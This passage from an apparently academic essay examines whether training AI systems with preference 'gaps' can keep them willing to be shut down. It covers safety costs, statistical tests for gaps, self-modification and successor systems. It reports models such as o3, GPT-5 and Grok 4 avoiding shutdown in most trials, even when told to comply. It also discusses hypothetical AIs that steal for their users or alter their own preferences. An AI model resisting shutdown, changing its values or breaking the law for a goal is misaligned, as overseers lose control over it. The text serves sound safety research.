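Developers may remove a gap if it makes their systems less useful. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance. The training experiments seem to be evidence against this, since the networks with gap training scored higher on new grids than those with ordinary training. Cullen and colleagues suggest that learning to randomize kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

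But Cullen and colleagues' usefulness measure compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for the run length it chose. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown time, or press a button to delay shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. An agent that always presses the button averages 4, and one that presses it at random half the time averages 3, yet both get a perfect usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from the ordinary sense of usefulness, and explain that rewarding the total value collected would teach the agent to prefer longer runs.

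Thornley gives an example in which the cost is much larger. An AI can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2, and it then earns another $100 if it is still running. Stealing makes early shutdown 99% likely, while working makes it only 1% likely. The AI steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early, although the user's expected gain falls from $100 to $3. Thornley replies that people can shut such an AI down and retrain it to care about the law. That is reasonable if the main aim is to keep control, but a company losing an expected $97 each time might prefer to train away the gap.

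An AI grant-maker that tossed a coin over every grant would be wasteful, and training that rewarded the total benefit to each group would discourage this. The AI might respond by adopting a single exchange rate between the groups' benefits, or by learning to choose a whole plan at random and stick to it. The shutdown experiments don't show which is more likely, because their rewards were designed to encourage randomness on every attempt.

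### Whether tests can find a gap

Researchers often study a language model's values by making it choose between pairs of outcomes and fitting a utility to each one. Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that utility functions fit larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. If this reflects how the models value things, gaps may become rarer as models improve. But a good fit is weaker evidence against gaps than it looks, because the model must choose even when it has no preference.

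Suppose an AI always picks H+ over H, but picks at random, with equal odds, between S and either of them. A tester offers each pair equally often, then fits the standard logistic model, in which a larger difference in utility makes the AI more likely to choose the better option.

| Choice | How often the AI makes it | What the fitted utilities predict |
|---|---|---|
| H+ over H | 100% | 82% |
| H+ over S | 50% | 68% |
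| H over S | 50% | 32% |

The fitted utilities put S halfway between H+ and H, which replaces the gap with a mild preference for H+ over S and another for S over H. The remaining errors look like noise.

A more flexible model also estimates how much the value of each option varies from one choice to the next. It can fit these three results almost perfectly by giving S a very wide spread. The tester can expose the mistake by adding S+, which the AI always picks over S but never reliably picks over H or H+. Because S+ always beats S, the spread of S must be small compared with the difference in value between the two animal grants. H ties with both grants, so its spread must be large compared with that difference, and therefore larger than the spread of S. But the same reasoning about H, H+ and S implies that S must have a larger spread than H. No set of independent spreads can fit all the choices,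 so a test that sweetens both options can distinguish this gap from noise.

A bounded gap needs a different test, in which the number of animals varies. An AI with a noisy but complete ranking should choose the animals more often as their number rises past a single break-even point. An AI that had a gap between 1,000 and 100,000 animals, and chose at random within it, would choose the animals about half the time throughout that range. Fitting an exchange rate to the second AI's choices would put a break-even point somewhere in the middle of the range and hide how wide the range is.

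Even careful statistics can't help if answers depend heavily on wording. In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Inferring a lasting preference about shutdown from the first prompt alone would have been badly wrong for at least two of these models. Tests of how models value people and animals could go wrong in the same way.

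### Whether an AI would fill the gap itself

An AI that reflects on its preferences can avoid the money pumps that exploit gaps by sticking to a plan, so these money pumps need not lead it to fill its gaps. But the agents Thornley proposes also violate Independence, which is a second weakness.

In his example, gamble X has an 80% chance of ending early with 1 paperclip and a 20% chance of ending late with 6. Gamble Y has a 20% chance of ending early with 1 and an 80% chance of ending late with 5. The AI prefers X, which is as good as Y if the run ends early and better if it ends late. Mixing each gamble equally with Z, which always ends late with 1 paperclip, reverses this preference, because the late endings then average about 1.8 paperclips for the mixture with X and about 2.8 for the mixture with Y.

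Thornley accepts that money pumps based on such reversals might lead an AI to change its preferences, and that it might then resist shutdown. He expects self-modification to be difficult and to take a lot of resources. He thinks an AI that didn't care when it was shut down would use the method that took the fewest resources, which people would probably notice. These are predictions about capable systems, and none of the training experiments let a model edit its own preferences.

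The grant-making AI avoids this pressure if it ranks gambles by unanimous expected score, because that rule satisfies Independence. If it is unsure which moral theory is true, it might still close its gap for a better reason, after finding a convincing argument for one of them. For a pluralist AI, closing the gap would mean changing its values.

An AI may also have no reason to object when someone else fills its gap, and the control prompts offer a little indirect evidence of this. After training, Qwen was nearly indifferent about influencing its shutdown when doing so required no sacrifice, which is how an agent with a gap should treat such a change. If it viewed a preference update that required no sacrifice the same way, it would not resist. Llama's reluctance to influence shutdown shows that training can also produce resistance to such changes, but it doesn't show that either model would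 protect its values. A developer who wanted a moral gap to last would probably have to train the AI to value keeping it.

### Whether successors would have gaps

Thornley is fairly optimistic that gaps would last when AI systems build other AI systems. The easiest way for an AI to get help is to copy itself, and an exact copy has the same gaps. To build a capable successor without gaps, the AI would probably need a new training process, and would then face the problem of making the successor do what it wants. People could also watch for such projects more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown.

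This argument covers an AI that wants more workers like itself, but not developers who replace one model with another or ask an AI to design a better one. Some participants in online discussions of AI safety argue that whenever it's possible to build a capable agent with gaps, it's just as easy to build a similarly capable one without them. The complete agent would often be simpler, because it wouldn't need a rule such as DSM to keep track of lost options.

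For the grant-maker, this is largely right. A single weight on the sentientist score could replace both the range of weights and the memory of past choices, and the AI would still avoid dominated plans. The experiments also fit the idea that preferences arise more easily than gaps. Before gap training, Qwen chose the longer run with probability 0.995, and the networks with ordinary rewards nearly always settled on one length. Yet the gap was not very hard to add, since one pass through the 2,048 training prompts, with 32 attempts at each, was enough for the two larger language models.

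Developers also want more than simplicity. They want an agent that accepts changes to its grants, and one with complete preferences has more reason to resist them. The single weight may be simple to program, but to choose it the developer must either answer the moral question that the gap left open or pick an answer arbitrarily.

A related argument is that useful training must eventually produce an agent that cares only about the state of the world and ignores any limits on how it acts. Critics answer that a utility function can cover actions and histories as well as results. For example, a developer could first train one AI to trade for profit, then train another to copy its legal trades and do nothing whenever the first would break the law. This might take about two training runs instead of one, which a company could well accept to avoid lawsuits and accidents.

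The reply is convincing about limits on action, but the law-abiding trader can have complete preferences, so it is not an example of a lasting gap. Still, the reply shows that developers can have good reasons to build something other than the simplest maximizer. Those reasons could weaken if AI systems do more of the work of designing their successors, especially if they treat their own limits as obstacles. A gap between two moral theories would be particularly easy to lose, because a successor that always funded health grants, or always funded animal grants, could look competent on any test that scored it by only one of the theories.
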